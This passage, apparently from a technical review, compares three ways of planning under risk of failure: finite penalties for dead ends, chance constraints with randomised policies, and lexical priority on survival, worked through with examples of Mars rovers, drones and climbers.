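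Their solution is to let the agent give up. In any state where the expected cost of continuing is D or more, it pays D and stops. The Bellman equation becomes

J(s) = min { D, min over actions a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′) ] }

No state can now cost more than D. This is equivalent to giving every state an action that costs D and leads straight to the goal. Every state then has a route that is certain to reach the goal, so the classical assumptions hold again and standard algorithms need only a small change.

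Giving up makes sense for the traveller who may miss a concert, because staying at home is a real option with a known cost. It makes less sense for a climber with a slim chance of getting down alive, because under the same rule a sufficiently costly attempt at survival is no better than dying.

Kolobov and colleagues also prove that, above some finite D, the optimal policies are the same as under an infinite penalty, where the planner maximises the probability of reaching the goal and uses cost only to break ties. The main reason is that a finite problem has a finite number of policies, so any policy that falls short of the best achievable probability does so by at least some minimum amount. Once D times that amount exceeds any possible saving in other costs, no such policy can be optimal.

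Suppose one action costs 1 and has a 50% chance of ending in a dead end, which has a penalty of D, while another costs 3 and always reaches the goal. The expected cost of the risky action is 1 + D/2, which equals the cost of the safe action when D is 4 and is lower when D is below 4. Minimizing expected cost therefore guarantees the safe choice only when D is above 4. This threshold is the saving from the risky action divided by the extra risk, or 2/0.5. If the chance of a dead end were one in a million, the same saving would put the threshold at 2 million.

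The theorem also needs a qualification, because the two criteria do not count the same costs. Suppose that two routes each have a 90% chance of reaching the goal. The first costs 20 in total, and its dangerous point comes after the agent has spent 1. The second costs 19, and the danger comes at the very end. The infinite-penalty criterion looks only at the cost of successful runs, so it favours the second route. The finite-penalty model includes failed runs, which gives

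first route: 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (1 + D) = 18.1 + 0.1 D

second route: 0.9 × 19 + 0.1 × (19 + D) = 19 + 0.1 D

The first route is better whenever D is high enough to make the journey worthwhile. A large enough penalty therefore guarantees the highest probability of success, but it can break ties differently.

Kolobov and colleagues compared finite and infinite penalties for dead ends on 21 planning-competition problems, six from Exploding Blocks World and fifteen from Drive. Most of the problems had unavoidable dead ends. They chose a finite penalty of D = 500 by inspecting the problems, and in every case the resulting policy was also optimal under the infinite-penalty criterion. Solving the finite-penalty version was at least ten times faster.

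The finite-penalty version had its largest advantage on problems where the agent could reach the goal with certainty. The infinite-penalty algorithm starts with an optimistic estimate of the probability of success. When the true probability is 1, this estimate is right from the start, but the algorithm can confirm it only by tracing every state that its preferred actions might reach.

These results support using a large penalty in practice, but Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to choose D. They find that a good value is usually easy to guess. However, they could check their guess because they had also solved the harder version of each problem, and someone who uses the penalty to avoid that work cannot make the same check.

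### Calculating a penalty from the environment

Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried to replace the guess with a calculation. In their undiscounted model, some absorbing states are goals and others are unsafe, and a safe policy is one that makes the probability of ending in an unsafe state as low as possible. They use two properties of the environment:

- The diameter is the longest expected time to reach an absorbing state, over all starting states and all policies that are sure to reach one eventually.
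- The controllability measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of a safe ending. For each pair of policies, it takes the largest difference in that chance over all starting states, and then it takes the smallest of these figures over all pairs.

Their bound, which they call the Minmax penalty, is

(highest reward − lowest reward) × diameter / controllability

unless some ordinary reward is already worse than this, in which case that reward sets the bound. The formula has the same structure as the threshold of 4 in the example above. The top line limits how much the agent could gain in ordinary rewards by choosing a riskier policy, and the bottom line is the least extra risk it would take in exchange.

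In 2023, Nangue Tasse and colleagues stated that any penalty larger than this bound makes every optimal policy safe, and that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe. The second claim fails in their own example, a four-state "chain-walk", so the bound is not an exact threshold.

The agent starts one step from an unsafe state and two steps from the goal, with an intermediate state on the way. Every move costs 1. The careful action leads to the intermediate state with probability 1 − p and to the unsafe state with probability p, and the reckless action reverses these probabilities. From the intermediate state, either action reaches the goal with probability 1 − p and otherwise leaves the agent where it is.

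The move into the intermediate state costs 1, and reaching the goal from there takes 1/(1 − p) moves on average, so the expected cost of this route is 1 + 1/(1 − p). For p below 0.5, the careful action is better whenever the penalty exceeds this amount. The diameter is 2, the controllability is 1 − 2p and rewards range from −1 to 0, so the published bound is 2/(1 − 2p).

| p | Penalty actually needed | Published bound |
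|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 2.11 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 2.33 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 2.67 | 10 |
| 0.49 | 2.96 | 100 |

At p = 0.25, a penalty of 3 is below the bound, yet the optimal policy is safe. The bound is exact only when p is 0. As p approaches 0.5, the two actions become almost identical, so the reckless one adds very little risk but also saves very little effort. The bound covers the case where the agent gets the largest possible saving for the smallest possible increase in risk, which never happens here.

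Later versions dropped the claim. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024) gives lower and upper bounds on the smallest sufficient penalty and reports that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do so efficiently in every case. The latest version, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), focuses on a simple learning rule. The agent tracks the highest and lowest state values it has estimated so far and uses the difference between them as the penalty for unsafe transitions.

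The 2023 experiments used essentially the same rule. In one, an agent had to cross a grid to a goal without stepping in lava. It earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 per step, and a random move replaced its chosen one 25% of the time. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried fixed penalties from 0 to 5. Small penalties produced policies that often ended in the lava, while large ones slowed learning. The learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well, and it grew when they made the agent's movements more random.

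In a harder test, a simulated robot had to reach a series of goals among obstacles. A collision ended the attempt with a reward of −1. The test compared an ordinary learning algorithm, the same algorithm with the learned penalty, and two constrained algorithms with their permitted cost set to zero. Each algorithm ran ten times, with attempts limited to 1,000 steps.

The constrained algorithms and the ordinary one still collided often. The learned penalty sharply reduced collisions, but the robot also collected less reward, partly because the reward favoured heading straight for the goal. This is good evidence that a penalty of 1 was too small and that a larger one could work where the constrained algorithms struggled. It does not show that the rule finds the right penalty in general, since the rule leaves out the controllability term, which matters when outcomes are random.

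The rule worked less well when collisions no longer ended the attempt. The robot still had fewer collisions than with the other methods, but it struggled to earn rewards while avoiding the obstacles. Nangue Tasse and colleagues note that their theory does not cover this case, because the unsafe states are no longer absorbing.

### Risk that can shrink to zero

Some problems have no finite threshold at all. Suppose that an agent chooses a number a between 0 and 1, such as the power setting of a machine. It earns a, and the machine fails with probability a². With a failure penalty of D, the expected reward is

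a − D a²

The slope of this expression is 1 − 2Da, so for any penalty D of at least 0.5 the best choice is a = 1/(2D). This is above zero for every finite D, so no finite penalty makes it best for the agent to avoid all risk by choosing a = 0.

Near zero, the reward is proportional to the setting a and the risk to a², so the ratio of reward to risk is proportional to 1/a. This ratio grows without limit as a approaches zero, so for any finite cost of failure, some setting above zero is low enough to be worth the risk.

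The two threshold theorems exclude this case in different ways. Massiani and colleagues assume deterministic outcomes, so an action cannot have a small probability of failure. Kolobov and colleagues assume a finite number of actions, which puts a lower limit on the extra risk of any less safe policy. If the machine's dial moves only in steps of 0.01, the lowest setting above zero earns 0.01 and has a failure probability of 0.0001, so any penalty above 100 makes zero the best choice. With steps of 0.001, the penalty has to exceed 1,000. In such a model, the step size determines the threshold, which grows without limit as the steps get smaller.

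Even when the choice is continuous, a large enough finite penalty suffices if the risk near the safe option is at least proportional to the reward. For example, if the machine failed with probability a/10 instead of a², the expected reward would be a(1 − D/10), and any penalty above 10 would make zero the best setting.

With a penalty of D, the probability of failure at the best setting is 1/(4D²), which is one in 10,000 for D = 50 and one in a million for D = 500. This risk is worth taking for a designer who regards D as the true cost of losing the machine. But a designer who uses a large D in place of a ban on failure gets only an approximation of one, because the agent will still take a small risk every time it faces the choice.

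### The practical cost of very large penalties

In theory, an enormous penalty protects against a poor estimate of the threshold, but Massiani and colleagues warn that in practice it can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems. An agent that runs into a huge penalty early in training may avoid everything nearby, even if the only route to the goal passes through that area.

Large penalties are also hard to learn from when failures are rare. With the penalty of 15,274 calculated earlier, an action that causes failure once in 10,000 attempts has an average loss of about 1.5 per attempt. But 1,000 attempts have a 90% chance of including no failure, in which case the estimated loss is zero. A single failure raises the estimate to about 15. The agent may need very many attempts before its estimate settles near the correct value, and each failure during learning may destroy a machine.

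A large failure cost also causes a problem of scale when the value function is approximate. If ordinary states are worth between 0 and 100 and failure is worth −15,274, an error of 0.1% of the full range is about 15, which could easily hide the differences between ordinary actions.

Optimisation methods that improve a policy in small steps suffer from ill-conditioning, meaning that the objective is far more sensitive to some settings than to others. In the machine example with D = 500, a method that adjusts a in proportion to the slope of the expected reward has to multiply the slope by less than 0.002, or it will keep overshooting. Suppose the policy also has a second setting b, and missing its ideal value by x lowers the expected reward by x²/2. With a multiplier of 0.001, the method needs nearly 700 steps to halve the error in b. Raising D to 5,000 and reducing the multiplier to match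 multiplies the number of steps by about ten.

Augmented Lagrangian methods, a standard family of optimisation techniques, reduce the difficulty by adjusting the penalty during optimisation and keeping it no larger than necessary. Some planning algorithms also work well with large penalties, as the speed of the D = 500 calculations shows. But Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, so the designer again needs to estimate the threshold.

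## The view that the probability of failure should be capped

An operator who does not want to assign a cost to losing a spacecraft can instead cap the probability of losing it and choose the lowest-cost plan within that limit. *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Ono, El Chamie and colleagues, 2016) describes how ground operators did this when deciding on course corrections for the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity before atmospheric entry. The probability of a successful landing had to be at least 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity.

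A limit of this kind is a chance constraint. The planner solves the problem

minimise expected cost, subject to P(failure at any point in the mission) ≤ limit

Wang and Gros (2022), in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, distinguish a limit on the probability of failure over the whole mission from a limit on each step. A plan with a 1% risk at every step satisfies a per-step limit of 1%, but over 100 steps it fails with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Per-step limits are popular for processes with no fixed end, where the probability of staying safe forever is usually zero. For missions that end, Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, argue that a limit on the whole mission generally makes more sense.

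Lu and Yi (2026) warn in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* that a limit on average damage may not control rare disasters. Suppose that one plan does 1 unit of damage on every run, while another does 100 units on one run in a hundred and none on the rest. Both average 1 unit, so a limit on the average allows both or neither. If the planner counts failure as 1 and everything else as 0, however, the average is the probability of failure, so limiting the average is the same as capping that probability.

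### A price that the solver finds

Ono and colleagues explain the method with the example of a driver who can take either of two paths. Path A has an expected cost of 20 and a 0.5% chance of failure. Path B costs 10 and has a 1.5% chance of failure. The limit is 1%, so a driver who has to pick one path must take A.

A standard way to solve larger problems of this type is to replace the limit with a charge for risk. The solver looks for the plan with the lowest value of

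cost + λ × (risk − limit)

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. It acts as a price on failure, much like a failure penalty, but the solver adjusts it to fit the limit. If the best plan at the current price is too risky, the solver raises the price, and if the plan is safer than necessary, the solver lowers it. With one limit, simple root-finding methods such as bisection find the right price quickly.

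Leaving out the limit, which is the same for both paths, A's total is 20 + 0.005λ and B's is 10 + 0.015λ. Both totals are 25 when λ is 1,000, which is the difference of 10 between the first terms divided by the difference of 0.01 in risk. The solver selects B when λ is lower than this and A when it is higher.

B breaks the limit, and A uses only half of the permitted risk. But the driver can choose between them by flipping a fair coin before setting out, and stay on the chosen path. The expected cost is then 15 and the probability of failure is exactly 1%, so randomising saves 5 compared with always taking A.

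### A good plan that no price selects

Now add a path C, with a cost of 17 and a risk of 0.9%. It is the best single path within the limit, because it is cheaper than A and B is not allowed. But it never has the lowest total:

| Price on failure | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 22.5 | 17.5 | 21.5 |
| 750 | 23.75 | 21.25 | 23.75 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 25 | 26 |
| 1,167 | 25.8 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
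| 1,500 | 27.5 | 32.5 | 30.5 |

C beats A only when the failure penalty is below 750, and beats B only when it is above about 1,167. A designer who tried every penalty would therefore never find C.

The reason is that a mixture of A and B does better than C. A driver who takes A with probability 60% and B with probability 40% has the same 0.9% risk as C but a lower expected cost, 16. On a graph of cost against risk, C lies above the straight line from A to B, and a penalty for failure can only select plans on the lower edge of the graph.

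The search over prices also gives a lower bound on cost. For any plan that meets the limit, λ × (risk − limit) is zero or negative, so the lowest total at any price cannot exceed that plan's cost. The highest lower bound is 25 − 1,000 × 0.01 = 15, at a price of 1,000. The best single path costs 17, so the duality gap is 2. The gap was 5 before C was available.

Randomising closes the gap because it makes every point on the line from A to B available. Ono and colleagues prove that the saving from randomising always equals the duality gap. The driver never needs to mix more than two plans with one limit, or more than K + 1 plans with K limits.

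Mixing two plans often saves little. In 200 simulated problems with randomly placed obstacles, it reduced the cost in 37, often only marginally, and made no difference in the rest. The saving was larger in a path-planning problem that limited the risk of hitting an obstacle to 2%. One policy had an expected path length of 130.8 and a risk of 0.64%, and another had a length of 98.7 and a risk of 2.28%. Choosing the second policy 83% of the time reduced the expected length to 104.2. But this comparison may overstate the gain, because Ono and colleagues looked for the best single policy by searching over penalties for failure, and such a search can miss a plan like C.

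### Why the right price is not enough

At a failure penalty of 1,000, always taking B has the same total as always taking A. A solver that finds the right penalty and then returns any plan with the lowest total could return B, which breaks the limit.

Massiani and colleagues give a smaller example in which the agent can either stay safe for no reward, or take a reward of 1 and fail one step later. The discount factor is 0.1, so a certain failure one step away counts as a risk of 0.1. With a limit of 0.01 on this discounted risk, the best policy takes the fatal action 10% of the time. The right penalty for failure is 10, because its discounted value is 0.1 × 10 = 1, which cancels the reward for the fatal action. But both actions are then worth 0, so every policy scores the same, including the one that always fails.

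This is a general difficulty with limits above zero. The best policy under such a limit is usually randomised, but an agent that maximises a total has no reason to randomise unless its actions tie, and when they do, the total does not determine how often to take each one. A limit of zero avoids the problem because it forbids the agent to leave the viability kernel, which is why a large enough penalty could work there. For any other limit, the solver has to check the risk separately and choose a mixture that meets the limit.

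Learning algorithms can also adjust the penalty for failure during training. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) raise it slowly for as long as the agent exceeds its limit. They tested this on a simulated Mars rover whose shorter routes passed more rocks, with limits of 1% and 50% on the probability of a crash. Their method learned faster and more stably than a standard Lagrangian method.

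They also compared the adjusted penalty with fixed penalties on six simulated robots, with a 25% limit on average motor torque. A fixed penalty of 0.1 reduced torque to 13.6% for a two-legged walker but left it at 32.8% for a swimming robot. The adjusted penalty brought all six robots to between 15.2% and 26.7%. Three ended slightly above the limit, so the method removes much of the guesswork in choosing a penalty but doesn't guarantee that the limit is met.

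### Planning under a mission-wide limit

Dynamic programming solves the Bellman equation backwards from the end of a mission. This method does not work with a mission-wide limit on the probability of failure, because the risk the agent may take in one state depends on the risk it would take in others.

Suppose a delivery drone meets a headwind on half its flights and a tailwind on the other half. In either wind, it can take a shortcut that has a 2% chance of causing a crash. The shortcut saves 10 in a headwind and 6 in a tailwind. If the overall chance of a crash is limited to 1%, the drone can take the shortcut in one wind but not in both. So whether it should take the shortcut in a tailwind depends on what it would have done in a headwind, although no flight meets both. Ayton and Williams (2018), in *Vulcan*, say this kind of dependence is why earlier algorithms had difficulty with large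 problems.

A fixed penalty λ for failure lets the planner settle each case separately. The drone takes the shortcut if doing so saves more than 0.02λ, so with any penalty between 300 and 500 it takes the shortcut only in a headwind. Wang and Gros prove that ordinary dynamic programming works when the penalty for risk is a constant plus a fixed multiple of the probability of survival. A strict limit does not have this form, because it amounts to a penalty of zero up to the limit and infinity beyond it.

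Even when failure carries a penalty, the state has to record whether the mission has already failed. An absorbing failure state does this automatically, but some missions continue after a violation, as when the drone strays into restricted airspace and flies out again. Schmid and colleagues add a yes-or-no entry to the state that records whether the drone has been safe so far, and give a reward of λ at the end if it has. Dynamic programming then finds the best policy for each λ, and bisection finds the smallest λ that makes the mission safe enough. The optimal solution mixes at most two deterministic policies. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024) applies linear programming to the same kind of problem, and also has the controller draw a policy at random at the start and keep it.

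Wang and Gros enforce the limit on the probability of failure without adding a penalty for failure. Their planner also tracks, for each possible state, the probability that the system is in that state and has not yet failed. This gives an exact solution, but it adds a whole function to the planner's state instead of a single number, and they demonstrate the method only on a two-step problem in one dimension.

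Other methods accept some loss of performance. One adds up the failure probabilities of all the steps and limits the sum, which is never lower than the true risk. For 100 independent steps with a risk of 0.01% each, the sum is 1% and the true risk is 0.995%, so little performance is lost. With a risk of 1% each, the sum is 100% and the true risk is 63%. Ayton and Williams derive a constraint that applies to each possible history separately and guarantees that the whole plan meets the limit. Their solutions were on average a few percent worse than optimal, and the method solved a problem with more than 10 trillion states in three minutes.

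Lu and Yi consider a limit on the probability that accumulated damage exceeds some budget. They include the remaining budget in the state and reduce it by the damage each action causes. The planner can then compute the probability of running out of budget for every combination of state, remaining budget and time, working backwards as it would for an ordinary value function. If the transition probabilities are unknown, the planner uses the worst ones consistent with its data. It can then use the same data to certify every policy it evaluates, without new trials for each one.

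With S states and A actions, the number of samples this requires is, up to logarithmic factors, proportional to

S × A × [ 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) ]

Here ε is the acceptable loss of reward, and ρ is the margin by which the comparison policy stays inside the limit. Halving the margin quadruples the second term. Lu and Yi prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. The result assumes that each action has few possible outcomes and that some planner can solve the remaining optimisation problem, which may take a very long time.

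For complicated machines, engineers may have to estimate the risk by simulation. In *Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Chaudhary, Armellin and colleagues (2026) start with a conventional spacecraft trajectory and train a controller to correct deviations from it. The training penalises the controller if too many simulated flights break a requirement. In one test, all 100,000 simulated flights from Earth to Mars came close enough for Mars to capture the spacecraft.

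100,000 simulated flights without a failure show with 95% confidence that the probability of failure is below about 0.003%, but only if the simulator is accurate. Chaudhary and colleagues also increased the random disturbances during flight. At about 30 times the normal level, every spacecraft still reached Mars, but their final positions were more spread out than the design allowed. At 49 times, 94.9% reached it, and at 60 times, only 61.4% did. A limit on the probability of failure is therefore only as reliable as the model used to estimate that probability.

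### Spending risk after a safe first half

A limit on the probability of failure applies to the whole mission, so a risk already taken counts toward it even if nothing went wrong. Suppose the limit is 1% and the plan takes a 0.5% risk in each half. After the vehicle survives the first half, the risk in the second can be at most 0.005/0.995, or about 0.5025%, which is slightly above 0.5% because the vehicle does not always reach the second half. If the operators instead allowed a 1% risk in the second half because the vehicle had survived the first, the plan's total risk would be 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.01, or about 1.5%.

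If the operators choose a safer first half before launch, with a risk of 0.1%, they can take a risk of about 0.9% in the second. They cannot make the same trade if the first half was safer only because of good luck. Suppose calm weather and a storm are equally likely, and the first half carries a risk of 0.1% in calm weather and 0.9% in a storm. If the second half always carries 0.5%, the total is about 0.6% in calm weather and 1.4% in a storm, which averages 1%. If the operators respond to calm weather by raising the second-half risk to 0.9%, the average rises to 1.2%, because the lower total in calm weather no longer offsets the higher total in a storm.

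Operators who replan halfway with a new 1% limit can therefore exceed the original limit. Replanning with the original penalty for failure avoids this conflict, because the penalty is the same at every stage and the best plan for the second half doesn't change.

The limit also applies only to the probability calculated at the start, so a plan can meet it while accepting near-certain failure in rare situations. Suppose a drone runs into a severe storm on 0.5% of its flights, landing safely then costs 5,000, and letting the drone crash adds no cost. Letting it crash in every storm uses half of a 1% limit and saves an average of 25 per flight. Schmid and colleagues call optimal policies of this kind "controversial" for many applications, because they can favour actions that are likely to violate safety when every safe action has a high cost. Their formulation also gives a drone no further incentive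 to leave restricted airspace once it has entered, because it can no longer earn the reward for a safe mission.

### Choosing the limit

Critics can object that the limit is arbitrary, since nothing in the method determines whether it should be 1% or 2%. The usual reply is that a penalty is harder to choose. Wang and Gros note that a high penalty may make a plan too cautious and a low one may make it too dangerous. Ono and colleagues add that a limit on the whole mission lets operators state intuitively how much risk they accept. Operators can also compare the limit directly with the failure rates of earlier missions.

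But choosing a limit still implies a penalty for failure, which may be one that nobody would have chosen. Ono and colleagues planned a simulated landing at East Margaritifer, a site on Mars, with a 0.1% limit on the risk of failure. They minimized the expected distance the rover would have to drive after landing to reach two scientific targets. The best single policy had a risk of 0.016% and an expected distance of 645.49. A riskier policy had a risk of 0.574% and an expected distance of 641.02. The optimal solution was to choose between them at random, with probability 84.9% for the first and 15.1% for the second.

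The two policies tie at a failure penalty of 4.47/0.00558, or about 800. The solution therefore treats losing the lander as equivalent to about 800 units of driving, when the planned drive is already about 645. A real mission team would presumably drive much farther to save its lander. A limit that sounds strict can thus hide a very low value for what is at stake. Limits are still useful, because the solver calculates the penalty anyway and the team can tighten the limit if the penalty looks absurd.

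The example also shows that a chance constraint treats all levels of risk below the limit as equally acceptable. Mixing the two policies makes failure about six times as likely and shortens the expected drive by only about 0.1%. The planner still chooses the mixture because, under the constraint, any saving justifies using all of the permitted risk.

Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, measured the same effect for a simulated robot that had to steer around two obstacles to reach a goal. A policy that first minimised the probability of failure had 9 collisions in 100,000 runs, and its successful runs cost 19.34 on average. When the probability of failure was instead capped at 5%, the average cost of a successful run fell to 16.10, but there were 3,014 collisions. Otsubo regards the first policy as too conservative. The second policy saves roughly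 108 units for each extra collision, which is about the cost of six successful trips, so whether Otsubo is right depends on how much a collision costs.

A planner can reduce this indifference by combining a limit with a failure cost. Otsubo also tested a version that kept the 5% limit but counted the costs of failed runs. When hitting the outer wall led to a cost of 1 per step, the robot hit it 250 times. When Otsubo raised that cost to 100, the robot stopped hitting the wall. The limit rules out plans that are too dangerous, and the cost makes the planner favor the safer of those that remain, but the designer must again choose how large the cost should be.

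### Leaving safety to a coin

Randomising is harder to defend when lives are at stake. A driver whose coin picks path B knows before leaving that the risk is 1.5%, above the limit. Passengers might reasonably feel that the limit was supposed to protect them on the trip they actually take, and that the chance they had of being sent on the safer path doesn't help them now.

Ono and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a landing site at random may sound unrealistic, so they give the example of a fleet of 1,000 vehicles, of which 999 must land safely. The best plan sends 849 to the safer site and 151 to the other, which requires no random choice and gives an expected loss of one vehicle. However, if the landings are independent, there is still a 26% chance of losing more than one, so the plan meets the requirement only on average. The 151 vehicles also face about 36 times the risk of the others,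 which would raise a question of fairness if they carried people.

For a single vehicle, Ono and colleagues say that whether a plan chosen by coin flip stays within the risk limit depends on the observer. Someone who knows the result of the flip may see a plan that breaks the limit, while someone who does not know it sees a risk within the limit. A defender of randomising could add that chance events such as the weather make any plan more dangerous on some runs than on others. However, operators can avoid the coin flip, whereas they cannot choose the weather.

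Operators who reject randomisation can use the best single plan and accept the duality gap. In the example with path C, this means a cost of 17 instead of 15. They then need a method that searches the plans directly, such as the mixed-integer programming that Ono and colleagues used for the 200 obstacle problems, because adjusting the penalty for failure would never lead them to C.

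## The view that survival should come before every other goal

A planner with a cap on the probability of failure may use up all the permitted risk to save a little fuel. Lexical priority rules this out by requiring the planner to first find the highest achievable probability of success and discard every plan that falls even slightly short of it. The planner then picks the remaining plan that uses the least fuel.

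Kolobov and colleagues propose this rule for planning an ascent of Everest. Every route carries some risk of death, and they assign the climber's death an infinite cost. Every route therefore has the same infinite expected cost, as with the rover that could not rule out a dead end, so the planner has to compare the probabilities of death instead. Teichteil-Königsbuch (2012) arrived at the same rule independently in *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems*.

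Putting survival first is most attractive where nobody can set an acceptable penalty for a death. Freire and Delgado (2017), in *GUBS*, prove that for any fixed failure penalty there is some problem in which the planner prefers the more dangerous policy. A planner that gives survival lexical priority always chooses the safest policy, so a mistake in the costs cannot make it choose a more dangerous one.

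### Reaching the summit and staying alive

Kolobov and colleagues treat reaching the goal and avoiding a fatal accident as the same thing. The workshop version of their paper, *Stochastic Shortest Path MDPs with Dead Ends*, describes the climbers' aim as "getting to the goal alive". The two aims differ when climbers can turn back. Suppose one plan reaches the summit 60% of the time, turns back safely 38% of the time and ends in death 2% of the time. For a second plan, the figures are 65%, 30% and 5%. Maximizing the probability of reaching the summit alive means choosing the second plan, although it is more than twice as deadly.

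A planner for an Everest climb can put survival first by defining the goal as being alive at the end, whether or not the climber reaches the summit. The best plan is then to stay at base camp. Anyone who sets out for the summit has accepted some risk of death in exchange for something else, so the Everest example is weaker support for an infinite penalty on death than it first appears. Putting survival first fits better when climbers cannot safely stay where they are, such as when a storm has trapped them at a high camp.

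### Solving the problem in two stages

Suppose that this party has three ways down to base camp, and that the cost is the time taken:

| Route | Hours | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 2 | 80% reach a sheltered col, 20% reach an icy shelf |
| Face | 7 | 80% reach base camp, 20% die |
| Gully | 3 | 75% reach base camp, 25% die |

From the col, the rest of the descent takes 4 hours and succeeds 90% of the time. From the shelf, it takes 10 hours and succeeds 40% of the time.

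The first stage of Kolobov and colleagues' method ignores time and finds P\*(s), the best achievable probability of reaching the goal from each state:

P\*(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) P\*(s′), with P\*(goal) = 1

The ridge gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8. The face also gives 0.8 and the gully 0.75, so P\* at the high camp is 0.8. The planner drops the gully and keeps the other two.

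The second stage finds the average time of the parties that survive. Of every 100 parties that take the ridge, 80 reach the col and 72 of those get down. The other 20 reach the shelf and 8 of those get down. So 72 of the 80 survivors, or 90%, came through the col, although only 80% of all the parties did. In general, the planner multiplies each transition probability by P\*(s′)/P\*(s), which turns it into the probability of that transition among successful runs. The equation for the least expected cost of success is then

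J(s) = min over the remaining actions a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × P\*(s′)/P\*(s) × J(s′) ]

For the ridge, this gives 2 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 6.6 hours. The face takes 7, so the party should take the ridge.

Dead ends have a P\* of zero, so they receive no weight and drop out of the second stage. This leaves an ordinary stochastic shortest path problem in which the goal is always reachable, and standard algorithms can solve it.

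### Why loops cause trouble

The first stage is harder than it looks. Value iteration, the standard algorithm, starts from a guess for every state and applies the equation repeatedly until the numbers stop changing. Suppose that the party can also wait at the high camp for an hour, after which nothing has changed. The equation for the camp becomes

P(camp) = max { 0.8, P(camp) }

Every number from 0.8 to 1 solves this equation. If the algorithm starts from 0, it rises to 0.8, the correct answer, but if it starts from 1, it stays there because waiting appears to keep the chance of success at 1, which is higher than any route down can offer.

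Starting the estimates at 0 is not always practical. The faster search algorithms save work by leaving unpromising states unexplored, but they are reliable only if their first estimates are optimistic. Kolobov and colleagues therefore add a check that runs when the estimates stop changing and traces where the best-looking actions lead. If those actions only loop, as waiting does here, the algorithm lowers the estimate and starts again. This check largely explains why the method was so much slower than a finite penalty in their experiments, but it also proves whether the goal can be reached with certainty. Ordinary shortest-path algorithms assume that it can.

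Correct probabilities do not fully solve the problem. Teichteil-Königsbuch points out that an action that leads back to the same state ties with the best action, since a party that waits an hour still has an 80% chance afterwards. But a party that always waits never gets down. The second stage removes this policy as long as waiting has a cost, because waiting forever then has infinite cost, so Teichteil-Königsbuch's equations require every action outside the goal to have a strictly positive cost.

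All this assumes that the planner knows the transition probabilities. For agents that have to learn by trial, *Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends* (Pereira and de Barros, 2026) presents two algorithms that did considerably better than standard discounted methods on grid and symbolic planning problems with dead ends.

### Any price for one chance in a billion

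The main objection to lexical priority is that it sets no limit on how much the planner will give up for a tiny gain in safety. Freire and Delgado describe a person who wants to cross a river above a waterfall. The person can walk 10,000 metres upstream to a perfectly safe bridge, or walk a shorter distance upstream and swim. Each attempt to swim forward succeeds 80% of the time, and otherwise the current carries the swimmer one place closer to the waterfall.

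Suppose the swimmer needs five successful attempts to cross and enters the water 18 places above the waterfall. The swimmer drowns only if the current carries them downstream 18 times before the fifth success, which has a probability of about 8 in 10 billion. The average cost of walking 18 metres and swimming across is about 24 units, and the cost of walking to the bridge is 10,000. A planner using lexical priority chooses the bridge. That choice implies that a life is worth at least 12 trillion metres of walking, about 80 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and the planner would make the same choice if the bridge were a million kilometres away. Freire and Delgado prove that for any cost, however large, and any gain in the probability of success, however small, there is a problem in which a planner following this rule accepts more than that cost for less than that gain.

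A defender might reply that a 10,000-metre walk has its own dangers, which a realistic model would include. Including them could well lead the person to swim, but only because swimming had become the safer choice, and the hours lost on the walk would still carry no weight.

Under this rule, cost matters only when two options have exactly the same probability of survival, so a tiny difference can decide the choice. In the storm example, the ridge and the face both give an 80% chance of survival. If the true figure for the face were 80.0000001%, the party would have to take it even if the descent lasted a week. Planners usually estimate such probabilities from data or simulations, so the difference that decides the choice may be far smaller than the error in the estimates. The rule also violates the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, under which a small enough chance of the worst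 outcome is worth accepting for a gain.

### What failed runs consume

A second objection is that the rule breaks ties by comparing the cost of successful runs alone. On that measure, the ridge takes 6.6 hours and the face takes 7, but most parties that reach the shelf die after a ten-hour descent, and their time is left out. Averaged over all parties, the ridge takes 2 + 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 7.2 hours, so the face is better.

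*Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends* (2017), which Teichteil-Königsbuch co-wrote, takes this second approach. Its criterion also maximises the probability of success first, but then minimises expected cost over all runs, including the cost the agent accumulates before it enters a dead end.

The original paper had argued for leaving failed runs out of the cost being minimised. In one of its test problems, an agent crosses a grid to a goal by one of two routes, each of which passes through two doors. Crossing a door makes the goal disappear 25% of the time, so the routes are equally likely to succeed. One route has a lower cost when the agent succeeds, but failing on it adds more to the cost of every later move. Planners that minimised discounted cost over all runs chose the other route because failure had a lower cost there, and their successful runs had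 a much higher cost as a result.

Roche, Watanabe and Chanel (2026), in *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends*, make a similar case with firefighting drones. If a drone crashes after ten seconds, those ten seconds did nothing to put out the fire, and the operator cares only about how many drones arrive and how quickly. They also show that counting failed runs can mislead a planner that uses a finite penalty. In their example, a safe route always succeeds and costs 20. A risky route succeeds 40% of the time at a cost of 25, and otherwise fails after spending 5. With a failure penalty of 10, the risky route has an expected cost of

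0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × (5 + 10) = 19

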